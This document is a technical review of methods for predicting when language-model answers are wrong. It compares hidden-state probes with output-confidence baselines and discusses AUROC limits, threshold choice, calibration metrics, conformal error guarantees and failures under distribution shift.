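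In a second task, the plausibility of an answer gave no clue to whether it was correct. The model had to verify the final position of an ant that moves around a grid, and a probe given only the proposed position scored exactly 0.500, no better than chance. On short paths, which the 0.6B model could partly follow, the margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the hidden-state probe 0.704. This gap of 0.118 is the largest in the study. On longer paths, both were close to chance. Hidden states may therefore help most on tasks that a model can partly do, although this evidence comes from one small model.

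Villuri and colleagues also had models write conclusions in their own words. Ten features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, matched or beat the probes. With keyword-based labels, the text features had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probe had 0.856. With labels from two judge models, the features led by 12 to 13 points for the 4B model. The models usually failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so the errors were visible in the text. These features would be much less useful for a stronger model that writes fluent wrong answers.

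### The choice of output score

A probe's advantage depends on which output score it is compared with. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, calculated the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers to fifty questions. They then chose among multiple-choice options by their position along this direction. On science questions, this method was 66.5% accurate with Gemma-2-2B, compared with 44.4% for choosing the option whose text the model assigned the highest probability.

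That baseline presents each option to the model separately, so its score also depends on how common the option's wording is. In a normal multiple-choice test, the model sees all the options with letters beside them, and its answer depends on the probabilities it gives the letters. A direction that beats the baseline may not beat a score based on letter probabilities, so a comparison should include both.

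The largest gains, 38 to 52 percentage points, were on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Cues in the wording of the answers could explain part of these gains, which could be tested by training a classifier on the answers alone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that hidden states contain more information about correctness than the model's output uses. Their comparison supports this for only one output score, and the direction was learned from fifty labelled examples while that score used none.

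### What remains after controlling for confidence

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured the overlap between probes and output confidence in 14 models. The target was each token's loss, not whether an answer was correct. Loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next in the text.

For GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the loss. After Carmichael controlled for the probability of the most likely token and the size of the hidden state, the partial correlation was 0.289, a fall of 44%. Across the 14 models, the fall averaged 60.3% and ranged from 43.8% to 75.8%.

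The partial correlation shrinks further under stricter controls. Adding the entropy of the output probabilities to the controls reduced it to 0.211 for GPT-2. In a separate test, Carmichael trained a small network to predict the loss from the last layer, and controlling for that network's predictions left a partial correlation of 0.140. So some of the signal in the middle layers is hard to recover near the output.

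The partial correlation depends heavily on the model. It was 0.313 for Mistral 7B but 0.093 for Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same number of layers and the same hidden-state size. Choosing a different layer didn't help. On the same Llama model, though, the linear probe of Obeso and colleagues clearly beat the uncertainty scores at detecting false entities in long texts, so a low partial correlation for token loss doesn't mean that every probe will fail.

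Carmichael also counted errors that the probe flagged and confidence missed, defining an error as any token with above-median loss. When each method flagged 20% of tokens, errors caught only by GPT-2's probe made up 14.9% of all errors, but random flags in place of the probe would have given 13.0%, because any unrelated method catches some of what another misses. At a 10% flag rate, the figures were 10.8% for the probe and 8.1% for random flags.

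On three question-answering tests, the exclusive catch at 20% was usually between 10.9% and 13.4% of errors. There is no random baseline for those tests, so it is hard to tell whether the probe helped. On the fluent falsehoods in TruthfulQA, its AUROC was only 0.499 to 0.568.

### The case for hidden knowledge

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence here that some models have more factual knowledge than their output shows. It defines knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question, in which the right answer gets the better score. Knowledge is hidden if a score based on the model's internals ranks the pairs better than any score based on its output. Because both answers in a pair are to the same question, differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the result.

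The study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the reference answer if it wasn't among them. They compared a linear probe with the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the model's estimate of the probability that an answer it is shown is correct.

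One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows Gemma 2 9B's scores, where a higher score means an answer is more likely to be right.

| Answer | Outcome | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | right | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | right | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | wrong | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
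| BMW engines | wrong | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | wrong | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | wrong | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

The two right and four wrong answers form eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The answer probability ranks the right answer higher in three of these pairs, P(True) in five, and the probe in all eight. But perfect ranking within a question doesn't by itself produce useful flags. Every probe score here is below 0.5, so a system that flagged answers with less than a 50% predicted chance of being right would flag all six, including the two right ones.

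Across the three main models, the probe's average score for knowledge was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%. P(True) was always the best output score, so comparing the probe with answer probabilities alone would have made the gap larger.

For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. However, the researchers supplied the right answer while the model generated the wrong ones, so a difference in format could have helped the probe.

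Gekhman and colleagues also addressed the fifth premise by ensuring that no person, company or work appeared in both the training and test questions, so the probe couldn't simply have memorised the facts. However, only the probe was trained on labelled examples, which may explain some of the gap between it and the output scores.

The threshold problem found by Villuri and colleagues can't account for this gap, because moving a threshold doesn't change the order of the answers. The tasks also differ greatly, since one study gives the model all the premises it needs and the other asks for obscure facts from memory. Ashuach and colleagues likewise found model-specific information for facts and none for mathematics. Some models probably hold factual information that their usual output scores don't capture, though the amount probably varies a lot between models.

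*Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model fitted to a language model's hidden states, using a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did. This adds some support for the fourth premise, but less than a comparison with output probabilities would, because written answers are a weaker baseline.

### Baselines to report

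| Baseline | Rival explanation it tests | How to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Longer answers are wrong more often | A regression on token count, plus the probe's AUROC among answers of similar length |
| Visible text | The wording reveals the errors | A word-based classifier and a fine-tuned language model |
| Question difficulty | The probe recognises hard questions | Subject, question length and number of steps, or another model's hidden states |
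| Output probabilities | The output already contains the signal | Average token probability, entropy and P(True), plus the logit margin for fixed choices |
| All of these combined | The cheap signals together are enough | One regression with the probe's score and one without it |

The comparison should also report within-question AUROC wherever the model gives both right and wrong answers to the same question. Each trained baseline needs the same labels, data splits and tuning effort as the probe. Output scores also need a fitted threshold before their accuracy or flags can be compared with the probe's.

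The most useful result is the gain from adding the probe to the combined baseline. Its confidence interval should come from resampling whole questions, because answers to the same question aren't independent.

The way signals are combined can also hide a good baseline. Kirin initially compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a handful of simple features, which left the simple features with almost no weight. Compressing only the hidden states and adding the simple features afterwards fixed this.

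## Setting a threshold and counting missed errors and false alarms

A predictor that outperforms signals that take less compute still needs a threshold before it can flag answers. Its AUROC is a poor guide to how well it will work at the one threshold an operator chooses, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold. For example, a probe from the AI company Goodfire, covered later, had a validation AUROC of 0.94 but a recall of only 0.56 in use. AUROC is still usually the main figure reported, and Li and colleagues make it the primary metric of their benchmark.

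### Ten thousand answers

A threshold fixes two rates. Recall, R, is the share of wrong answers that the system flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right answers that it flags. If π is the base rate, then

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

coverage = 1 − πR − (1 − π)F

error rate among unflagged answers = π(1 − R) / coverage

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and coverage is the share of all answers that the system lets through.

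Suppose the risk scores of right answers follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and those of wrong answers follow the same curve shifted up by 1.81 standard deviations. This gives an AUROC of 0.90. A threshold that flags 5% of the right answers lies 1.64 standard deviations above their average. That is just below the average for wrong answers, so the threshold catches about 57% of them. The table applies this threshold to 10,000 answers at two base rates.

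| | 20% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 1,133 | 113 |
| Missed errors | 867 | 87 |
| False alarms | 400 | 490 |
| Precision | 74% | 19% |
| Coverage | 85% | 94% |
| Error rate among unflagged answers | 10.2% | 0.9% |

When 20% of the model's answers are wrong, about one in ten unflagged answers is still wrong, so the flag only halves the error rate. When 2% are wrong, the same predictor and threshold produce four false alarms in every five flags.

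Normal curves are an idealisation, but they fit at least one real probe well. For an AUROC of 0.905 and a false-alarm rate of 10%, they give a recall of 72%, the same as Obeso and colleagues measured for their LoRA probe on the 70B model.

Test sets often contain a much higher share of errors than real use does. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes a monitor that detects when an agent stops before finishing a task and reports no error. At a threshold that flagged 10% of successful runs, it caught 63% of failed ones. In a test set like the paper's main one, where 596 of 660 runs failed, about 98% of such a monitor's flags would be correct. That share would fall to 25% if 5% of runs failed, and to 6% if 1% failed. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the monitor to rank runs for human review, not to replace it.

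Precision also depends on which right answers the predictor scores. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a related problem, detecting agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised about 12 false alerts for every true one at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, when 2% of runs contained attacks. Its precision was 11.7% when all the runs without attacks were ordinary, but 3.9% when they were all hard cases. A reliability predictor tested only on easy right answers could look much more precise than it will be in use.

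Some papers report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the base rate of wrong answers. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) points out that random guessing gets an area equal to that base rate. An area of 0.30 is therefore far better than chance when 2% of answers are wrong, but only slightly better when 20% are.

### Equal AUROCs, different flags

Two predictors with the same AUROC can miss very different shares of wrong answers when the operator can tolerate only a few false alarms. In the example above, the scores for right and wrong answers were equally spread. The next table changes the spread for wrong answers and adjusts the shift to keep the AUROC at 0.90.

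| Spread of wrong answers' scores | Recall at 1% false alarms | Recall at 5% | Recall at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half that of right answers | 4% | 34% | 97% |
| Equal | 30% | 57% | 90% |
| Double | 61% | 73% | 88% |

A team with few reviewers would want the predictor in the last row, while a team that must catch nearly every error and can review a third of its answers would want the one in the first row.

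Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports that monitors combining hidden states with visible text can have a high AUROC and still miss many of their targets at a fixed threshold. One monitor recognised high-stakes requests with an AUROC of 0.957, and another predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.935. With thresholds set in advance for at most 5% false alarms, the first caught 64% of its targets and the second caught 72%. The monitor with the higher AUROC caught a smaller share, but the results aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ.

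The operator also has to decide what counts as one false alarm. Suppose a system scores each step of a run separately and flags the run if any step crosses the threshold. If the steps are independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per step becomes 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, for a ten-step run and 64% for a twenty-step run. In one of Gao's tests, an agent attempted each case ten times, and the false-alarm limit of 5% applied to the whole case. At that limit, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 over single attempts detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

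### Checking the probabilities

If users will see the score as a probability, or the threshold depends on it being one, the team needs a measure that penalises wrong probabilities. The Brier score does this:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (p − y)²

Here p is the risk score, and y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The ten answers at the start of this report have a Brier score of 0.18. Giving every answer a risk score of 0.40, the base rate of wrong answers, would score 0.24, so the predictor does somewhat better. The Brier score depends on both ranking and calibration, so a poor score could come from either.

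Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at calibration alone. It sorts the answers into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its share of wrong answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / N) · |share wrong in bin − average score in bin|

*HalluScan* (2026) uses ten bins, a common choice. If the ten answers are instead split into two bins at 0.5, the upper bin has an average score of 0.73 and 60% wrong answers, and the lower bin has an average score of 0.25 and 20% wrong answers, which gives an ECE of 0.09. With ten bins of equal width, each bin holds one answer and the ECE is 0.36. Because the result depends so much on the number of bins, an ECE from a small test set is close to meaningless.

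A confidence score can rank answers well and still give very bad probabilities. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, had the reasoning model Qwen3-14B state its confidence in its answers to EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions. The stated confidence ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.812, but its ECE was 0.529 because the model was far too confident and was right only about 27% of the time. Its Brier score was 0.455, more than twice that of a constant guess of 27%. A probe on the hidden state just before the answer had an AUROC of 0.913, an ECE of 0.014 and a Brier score of 0.097, even though it was trained on questions from a different collection.

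Zhao shows that the scale of confidence scores can be arbitrary. Four formulas for turning the same token probabilities into confidence ranked the solutions identically, but their ECEs ranged from 0.133 to 0.265. Each formula gave nearly the same confidence to every solution, so its ECE mostly measured the gap between that confidence and the overall accuracy of 63%.

Wrong probabilities are easier to fix than poor ranking. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, rescaling a probe's scores cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.024 to 0.009 for the 8B model. Rescaling that preserves the order of the scores cannot change the probe's AUROC, which was about 0.81.

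### The risk-coverage curve

When the system withholds flagged answers, the operator mainly wants to know how many answers get through and how many of those are wrong. A risk-coverage curve shows both for every threshold. It plots the error rate among the answers let through against the share let through, starting with the lowest-risk answer and adding the others in order of increasing risk score.

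For the ten answers, the error rate is 0% at 20% coverage, 33% at 30%, 17% at 60% and 40% at full coverage. It jumps at 30% because answer H, which has the third-lowest score, is wrong.

Papers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. Like AUROC, this area doesn't show how predictors differ at a particular threshold. In Zhao's main experiment, length and the entropy method had nearly equal areas, 0.310 and 0.311. But at the 73.7% coverage discussed earlier, 65.6% of the solutions chosen by length were right, compared with 68.8% for the entropy method. The area also rises with the base rate of errors, so it can't be used to compare predictors on models with different error rates.

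### Choosing a threshold from costs

Let M be the cost of a missed error and C the cost of a needless review. If p is a calibrated probability that the answer is wrong, flagging is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

flag if p > C / (C + M)

If a missed error is ten times as bad as a needless review, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The common default of 50% is right only when the two are equally bad. The rule goes back to work by C. K. Chow in 1957 and 1970. *Removable Defects* (2026) concludes that the threshold is an economic quantity, and that a system is badly built if its operators can't change the threshold when the stakes change.

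If the scores aren't calibrated, the team can instead try each threshold on labelled answers and choose the one with the lowest total cost:

total cost = N · [π(1 − R)M + (1 − π)FC]

For the same 10,000 answers, with equal spreads, suppose each missed error adds M = 10 to the total loss and each false alarm adds C = 1. When 20% of the answers are wrong, the best threshold flags 34% of the right answers and catches 92% of the wrong ones, for a total loss of about 4,300, compared with about 9,100 at the 5% false-alarm threshold. When 2% are wrong, the best threshold flags under 4% of the right answers and catches 51% of the wrong ones, for a loss of about 1,300. Keeping the threshold chosen for the 20% base rate would raise the loss to about 3,500, more than the 2,000 from flagging nothing.

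A threshold tuned on a test set with many errors can be worse than having no flag. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every wrong answer the system sends them, so it overstates the value of flagging if they miss some.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Sometimes an operator has no set penalties for missed errors and false alarms but has promised a limit, such as at most 10% wrong among the answers let through. The simplest approach, one of two in *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), is to pick the threshold that lets through the most labelled answers while keeping the error rate among them within the limit. That error rate may be low by luck, especially when many thresholds were tried.

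Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, add a safety margin:

1. Set aside labelled answers for calibration, and fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
2. At each threshold, count the n answers let through and the k wrong ones among them.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. The simplest is k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. An exact binomial bound is usually tighter.
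4. Choose the threshold that lets through the most answers while its bound stays within the limit. If none qualifies, report that the limit is unattainable.

Suppose 30 of 500 answers let through are wrong, and δ is 5%. The observed error rate is 6%, the simple bound is 11.5% and the exact bound is about 8%. Of the two bounds, only the exact one meets a limit of 10%.

Each threshold tested could pass by luck, so the proof divides δ by the number of thresholds. The published algorithm instead tests every observed score as a threshold at the full δ and continues after a failure, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, starts from the strictest threshold and stops at the first failure, which keeps the guarantee valid without dividing δ.

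Dong and Shinnou tested seven models, using semantic entropy as the score. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B got 11.5% of questions wrong. With the exact bound, it could answer 94% of questions under a 10% limit and 72% under a 5% limit. Qwen2.5-3B got 16.3% wrong and could answer 52% under the 10% limit. Under the 5% limit, 34 of 100 random splits of the data gave no threshold.

Finding no threshold counts as a success under the guarantee, which can mislead. Vicuna 13B got 35% of commonsense questions wrong, and only 14 of 100 splits gave a threshold for the 5% limit. In those 14, the error rate on test questions averaged 5.5%, which is above the limit.

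#### What the limit applies to

Conformal methods differ in what they guarantee. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes conformal risk control for withheld answers. It limits the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, counting a withheld answer as no error. In the first example with 20% of answers wrong, 867 of 10,000 questions receive an unflagged wrong answer. That is 8.7%, within a 10% limit. But 10.2% of the answers let through are wrong, which would exceed a 10% limit on errors among those answers. Other conformal methods guarantee that a set of candidate answers contains an acceptable one. According to *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), that guarantee doesn't generally control the error rate among accepted answers either.

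#### When no method can meet the limit

Kotte gives a quick test of whether a limit is realistic. If a share μ of all answers is wrong and the limit on answers let through is α, the system must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its answers. A perfect predictor reaches this minimum by withholding only wrong answers. With 20% wrong and a limit of 10%, the minimum is 11%. The predictor with an AUROC of 0.90 and equal spreads would have to withhold about 16%.

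Kotte then tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit, with limits from 5% to 20%. Only 51 to 80 of them, depending on the confidence bound, had a qualifying threshold, and all of those thresholds stayed within the limit on the main test split. Most tasks were too hard for the models. On one set of factual questions, about 80% of answers were wrong, and no threshold qualified even at the 20% limit.

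#### What the guarantee assumes

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration answers and future answers behave like random draws from the same population. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and applied the threshold to another, the error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. In Gao's agent test, thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0%.

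The labels used to set a threshold also have to be right. Liu and colleagues studied models that translate questions into database queries. The usual label counts a query as right if it returns the same result as a reference query on one database, which a wrong query can do by coincidence. Thresholds set with these labels to limit errors to 10% gave error rates of 20.0% and 17.2% for two models when SQL experts judged the answers. Stricter automatic labels also disagreed with the experts, rejecting many answers they accepted and accepting some they rejected.

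Finally, to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, a team needs at least 59 independent right answers, as Gao calculates. The safest threshold the team can set from these answers is their highest score. That threshold is too low only if all m answers fall in the bottom 95% of scores for right answers. The probability of this is 0.95^m, which first drops below 5% at m = 59. By the same arithmetic, guaranteeing that at most 5% of errors are missed requires at least 59 wrong answers. If 2% of answers are wrong, the team would need to label about 3,000 answers to find that many.

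### How uncertain an AUROC can be

The AUROC is an estimate, and its precision depends mainly on the size of the smaller group of answers, right or wrong. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested four detectors on two small models compressed to run on phones and laptops. Out of 200 trivia questions, Llama 3.2 3B got 12 right and Qwen2.5-3B got 5. The table gives AUROCs with 95% intervals. The overlap method measures how many words an answer shares with five other samples.

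| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B (12 right) | Qwen2.5-3B (5 right) |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) |
| Word overlap | 0.836 (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | 0.892 (0.798–0.964) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) |

For Llama, the AUROC interval for semantic entropy runs from chance to a level that many researchers would call strong. The bootstrap produces these intervals by redrawing the test answers at random many times and recomputing the AUROC each time. Qwen has only five right answers to redraw, so its intervals are probably too narrow.

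A rough formula gives a second opinion. For equally spread normal scores and an AUROC of 0.90,

standard error ≈ 0.15 · √(1/wrong answers + 1/right answers)

For 200 answers, the 95% interval is about ±0.04 if 100 are wrong and 100 are right, but about ±0.13 if 195 are wrong and 5 are right.

Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking of detectors inverts between the two models, with a rank correlation of −0.80. This conclusion is too strong, because a random ordering of four detectors would give a correlation at least that negative one time in six. The data also can't show that the simple overlap method is as good as the others, since wide, overlapping intervals are compatible with large differences. A better comparison would repeatedly resample the questions and compute the difference between two detectors on each sample.

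*PARALLAX* (2026), the comparison of 22 detection methods described earlier, doesn't treat an AUROC above 0.85 as reliably high if the lower end of its interval is below 0.80.

Even a precise AUROC estimate can leave the flag's recall uncertain. If 2% of answers are wrong, about 2,900 labelled answers would be enough to estimate an AUROC of 0.90 to within 0.04. Only about 57 of them would be wrong, so a measured recall of 57% could still be off by 13 percentage points in either direction.

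## Testing on new subjects and tasks

Even a very large test set measures recall only for answers like the ones it contains. Distribution shift is any difference between the cases used to train the predictor and the cases it is applied to later. The topic may change from history to medicine, the answer format from a few words to a page or a single letter, or the task from recalling facts to summarising a document. The phrasing may also change, as when a user asks which of two claims is *not* true.

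Some shifts change only how common each kind of case is. If a predictor's probabilities are right for every kind of case, they would stay right under these shifts. Shifts that change how the signals relate to errors are more damaging, because a pattern associated with wrong answers in training can be associated with right ones elsewhere.

### A cue that stops working

Suppose a probe reads two features of each answer. One is a real warning sign, present in 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones in every dataset. The other records whether the prompt contained a table. The training set has 100 answers to prompts with tables, of which 80 are wrong, and 100 answers to other prompts, of which 20 are wrong. If the features are otherwise unrelated, logistic regression gives

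log-odds of error = 1.69 · (warning sign) + 2.77 · (table) − 2.23

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The table gets the larger weight because it separates the training answers better. A threshold of 50% risk corresponds to log-odds of 0, so the system flags every answer to a prompt with a table and no others. The next table applies this probe to four datasets in which half of the answers are wrong.

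| Dataset | AUROC | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set: errors more common with tables | 0.86 | 80% | 20% |
| Errors equally common with and without tables | 0.60 | 50% | 50% |
| Errors less common with tables (20% against 80%) | 0.26 | 20% | 80% |
| No tables at all | 0.70 | 0% | 0% |

The warning sign alone would have an AUROC of 0.70 in every row. Adding the table raises the AUROC by 0.16 on the training set but lowers it in the next two rows. In the last row, the predictor ranks answers as well as the warning sign allows but flags none of them, a failure that AUROC would not detect.

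RAGTruth's data-to-text task, described earlier, is a real cue of this kind.

### Near-chance results on another dataset

Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and applied them to SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. With Llama 2 7B, the AUROC of logistic regression fell from 0.795 to 0.514, that of SAPLMA from 0.749 to 0.552, and that of ReDeEP from 0.732 to 0.516. The other two detectors also scored close to 0.5 on SQuAD.

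The thresholds led one SAPLMA network to flag too many answers in SQuAD and another to flag too few. The network trained on all RAGTruth tasks caught every wrong answer, but its precision was only 26% because it flagged nearly everything. The one trained only on RAGTruth's questions caught 0.5% of the wrong answers. These results are close to the extremes that the probe in the example would reach on datasets with only tables or no tables.

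Methods that fit no weights can have the same problem if their settings need tuning. With Llama 3 8B, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.622 on the Dolly dataset after tuning on Dolly, but 0.501 after tuning on RAGTruth. Its recall was 87% both times because its threshold was low enough to flag most answers, so a team that checked only recall would have missed the drop.

The fall from 0.795 to 0.514 exaggerates the loss of error detection, since much of the 0.795 came from recognising the task. In a separate test within RAGTruth, Dubanowska and colleagues trained logistic regressions on one task at a time, using the layer that had worked best for all tasks together. The AUROC averaged about 0.58 on the same task and 0.52 on a different one. Chance is 0.5, so the regressions had little ability to detect errors even on the task they were trained on, and they lost most of it on a different task.

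### Statements with "not" in them

A score with an AUROC near 0.5 carries no information, while one with an AUROC near 0 is still informative but ranks in reverse order. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found this reversal in Llama 3.1 8B in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*.

They fitted a linear probe at each of the model's 32 layers to separate true from false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this form. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they scored true statements as false and false ones as true. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both forms.

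The explanation uses two directions in the hidden states, which an earlier study had identified. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. One direction follows t. The other follows n·t, so it reverses when the statement contains "not". A probe that puts weights g and q on them computes

score = g·t + q·n·t = (g + q·n)·t

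Affirmative statements get (g + q)·t, so we can't tell from the training data how the total divides between g and q. Negated statements get (g − q)·t, so their ranking is correct if g is larger, reversed if q is larger, and useless if the two are equal.

The measurements fit this account. At layer 7, the direction that depends on negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction explained about 10%. Each explained about 33% at layer 12, and the general direction dominated in the middle layers after that.

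No single layer worked for every task, though. Probes could detect the truth of arithmetic statements, and of statements that require counting over five or six cities, only in later layers. Probes trained on simple facts also worked less well on statements that took more steps to check. The model was given all the statements rather than generating them, so the experiment shows how a truth direction can fail but not how often it fails on a model's own wrong answers.

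### More encouraging results

*SpikeScore* is a method designed for transfer. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, let the model answer a question and then continued the conversation with follow-up prompts, for 20 turns in all. A network of the SAPLMA type, trained on one dataset, scored every reply. If s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on are these scores, SpikeScore is the largest value of

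|sₖ₊₁ − 2sₖ + sₖ₋₁|

Scores of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3 give 1.0, while a steady rise from 0.3 to 0.4 to 0.5 gives 0. The idea is that a model that starts with a wrong answer is more likely to reverse itself abruptly later. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the result unchanged, so an offset shared by a whole dataset cancels out.

The researchers trained on each of six datasets in turn and tested on the other five. The datasets cover trivia, commonsense questions, multilingual reading comprehension, conversations about a passage, competition mathematics and arithmetic word problems. The table gives average AUROCs. ICR Probe uses attention and changes in hidden states between layers.

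| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA on the first answer | 0.569 | 0.576 | 0.571 | 0.579 |
| Best method without training | 0.650 | 0.702 | 0.670 | 0.694 |
| ICR Probe | 0.746 | 0.744 | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| SpikeScore | 0.747 | 0.786 | 0.747 | 0.787 |

The gain over SAPLMA is large for every model, but the gain over ICR Probe is about 0.04 for two models and at most 0.01 for the other two. Much of the benefit comes from the conversation itself. For Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity alone had an AUROC of 0.643. Applying the spike formula to the perplexity of each reply raised this to 0.716 without any labelled answers.

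The method also worked on answers written using retrieved documents. When trained only on CoQA, the set of conversations about passages, it reached an AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B of 0.795 on TriviaQA and 0.815 on RAGTruth, compared with about 0.60 for SAPLMA on both.

Deng and colleagues derive a lower bound of 0.775 on the AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher SpikeScore than a right one. The proof assumes, among other things, that wrong answers have more than twice the average SpikeScore of right ones. They checked the assumptions on the same six datasets, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold on others. For three of the six training sets, the reported average AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B is below the bound, at 0.745 to 0.772. This may be because the bound applies to all the test answers pooled together, whereas the reported figures are averages over datasets.

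AUROC usually levelled off only after 15 to 20 turns, so each answer needs a long extra conversation. The delay could be acceptable for checking a medical report, but hardly for a chatbot that has to reply within seconds.

#### Frozen detectors on nearby tasks

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested smaller shifts. Each prompt listed eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a request for the word paired with one of the nouns. A probe decoded the correct word from the model's hidden state. The risk was high if the probe was confident of a different word from the model's answer, and low if it was confident of the same word.

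The researchers then froze the probe and changed the vocabulary, the distracting text, or the amount of interference. Across six models, the probe's AUROC exceeded that of the model's own confidence by 0.100 on average (95% interval 0.065 to 0.136), compared with 0.120 when nothing was changed. The probe had the higher AUROC for every model under each single change. When two changes were combined, its average advantage was about 0.07, and for one model, OLMoE-1B-7B, its AUROC was lower than that of the model's confidence by 0.081 in one combination and 0.149 in the other.

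This is decent evidence that a probe can still work when the content changes but the task stays the same. We can't infer much about its absolute performance, because its advantage can stay constant while both scores get worse. The comparison under shift also doesn't include the entropy of the model's output as a baseline. Without a shift, the probe's average lead over entropy across 16 models was only 0.025, with an interval that included zero.

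Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested their error detector on questions with the same format but a different subject. In one example, the model had to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart, given that the musician recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with the All-Stars. The model chose Clapton, which the second clue rules out. The detector removes the keyword that most affects the choice and measures how the remaining keywords then affect it. Removing a misleading keyword that caused an error often leads the model to the right answer, while removing the decisive clue behind a right answer tends to leave the model undecided.

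They trained a classifier on these measurements for questions about scientists, froze it, and applied it to questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. With Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was 0.931, compared with 0.612 for SAPLMA. The gap is convincing, but it isn't mainly due to how well the methods transfer. SAPLMA had already scored only 0.657 on the scientists, so it fell by just 0.045 on the new subjects. The keyword method rose from 0.794 to 0.931, which suggests that the new questions were easier for it.

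The method needs two candidate answers and many passes through the model. It was also weaker on grade-school mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.747 against 0.806 for the best detector based on hidden states. Errors in these problems can build up over many steps, and removing one word may not expose them.

### What counts as a good score on a new task

A transferred probe with an AUROC of 0.65 may have lost most of its ability, or the new task may be hard for any detector. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained and tested detectors separately on each dataset in *OpenHalDet*. Their results don't measure transfer, but they show how much the attainable AUROC varies between datasets. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

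| Task | SAPLMA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and calling software tools | 0.932 | 0.832 |
| Mathematics | 0.833 | 0.783 |
| Question answering | 0.810 | 0.760 |
| Code | 0.712 | 0.638 |
| Multilingual reading comprehension | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| News summaries | 0.666 | 0.644 |

If a probe trained on another task scored 0.65 on news summaries, it would do almost as well as SAPLMA trained on summaries, but the same score on tool calls would be far below that of SAPLMA trained on tool calls.

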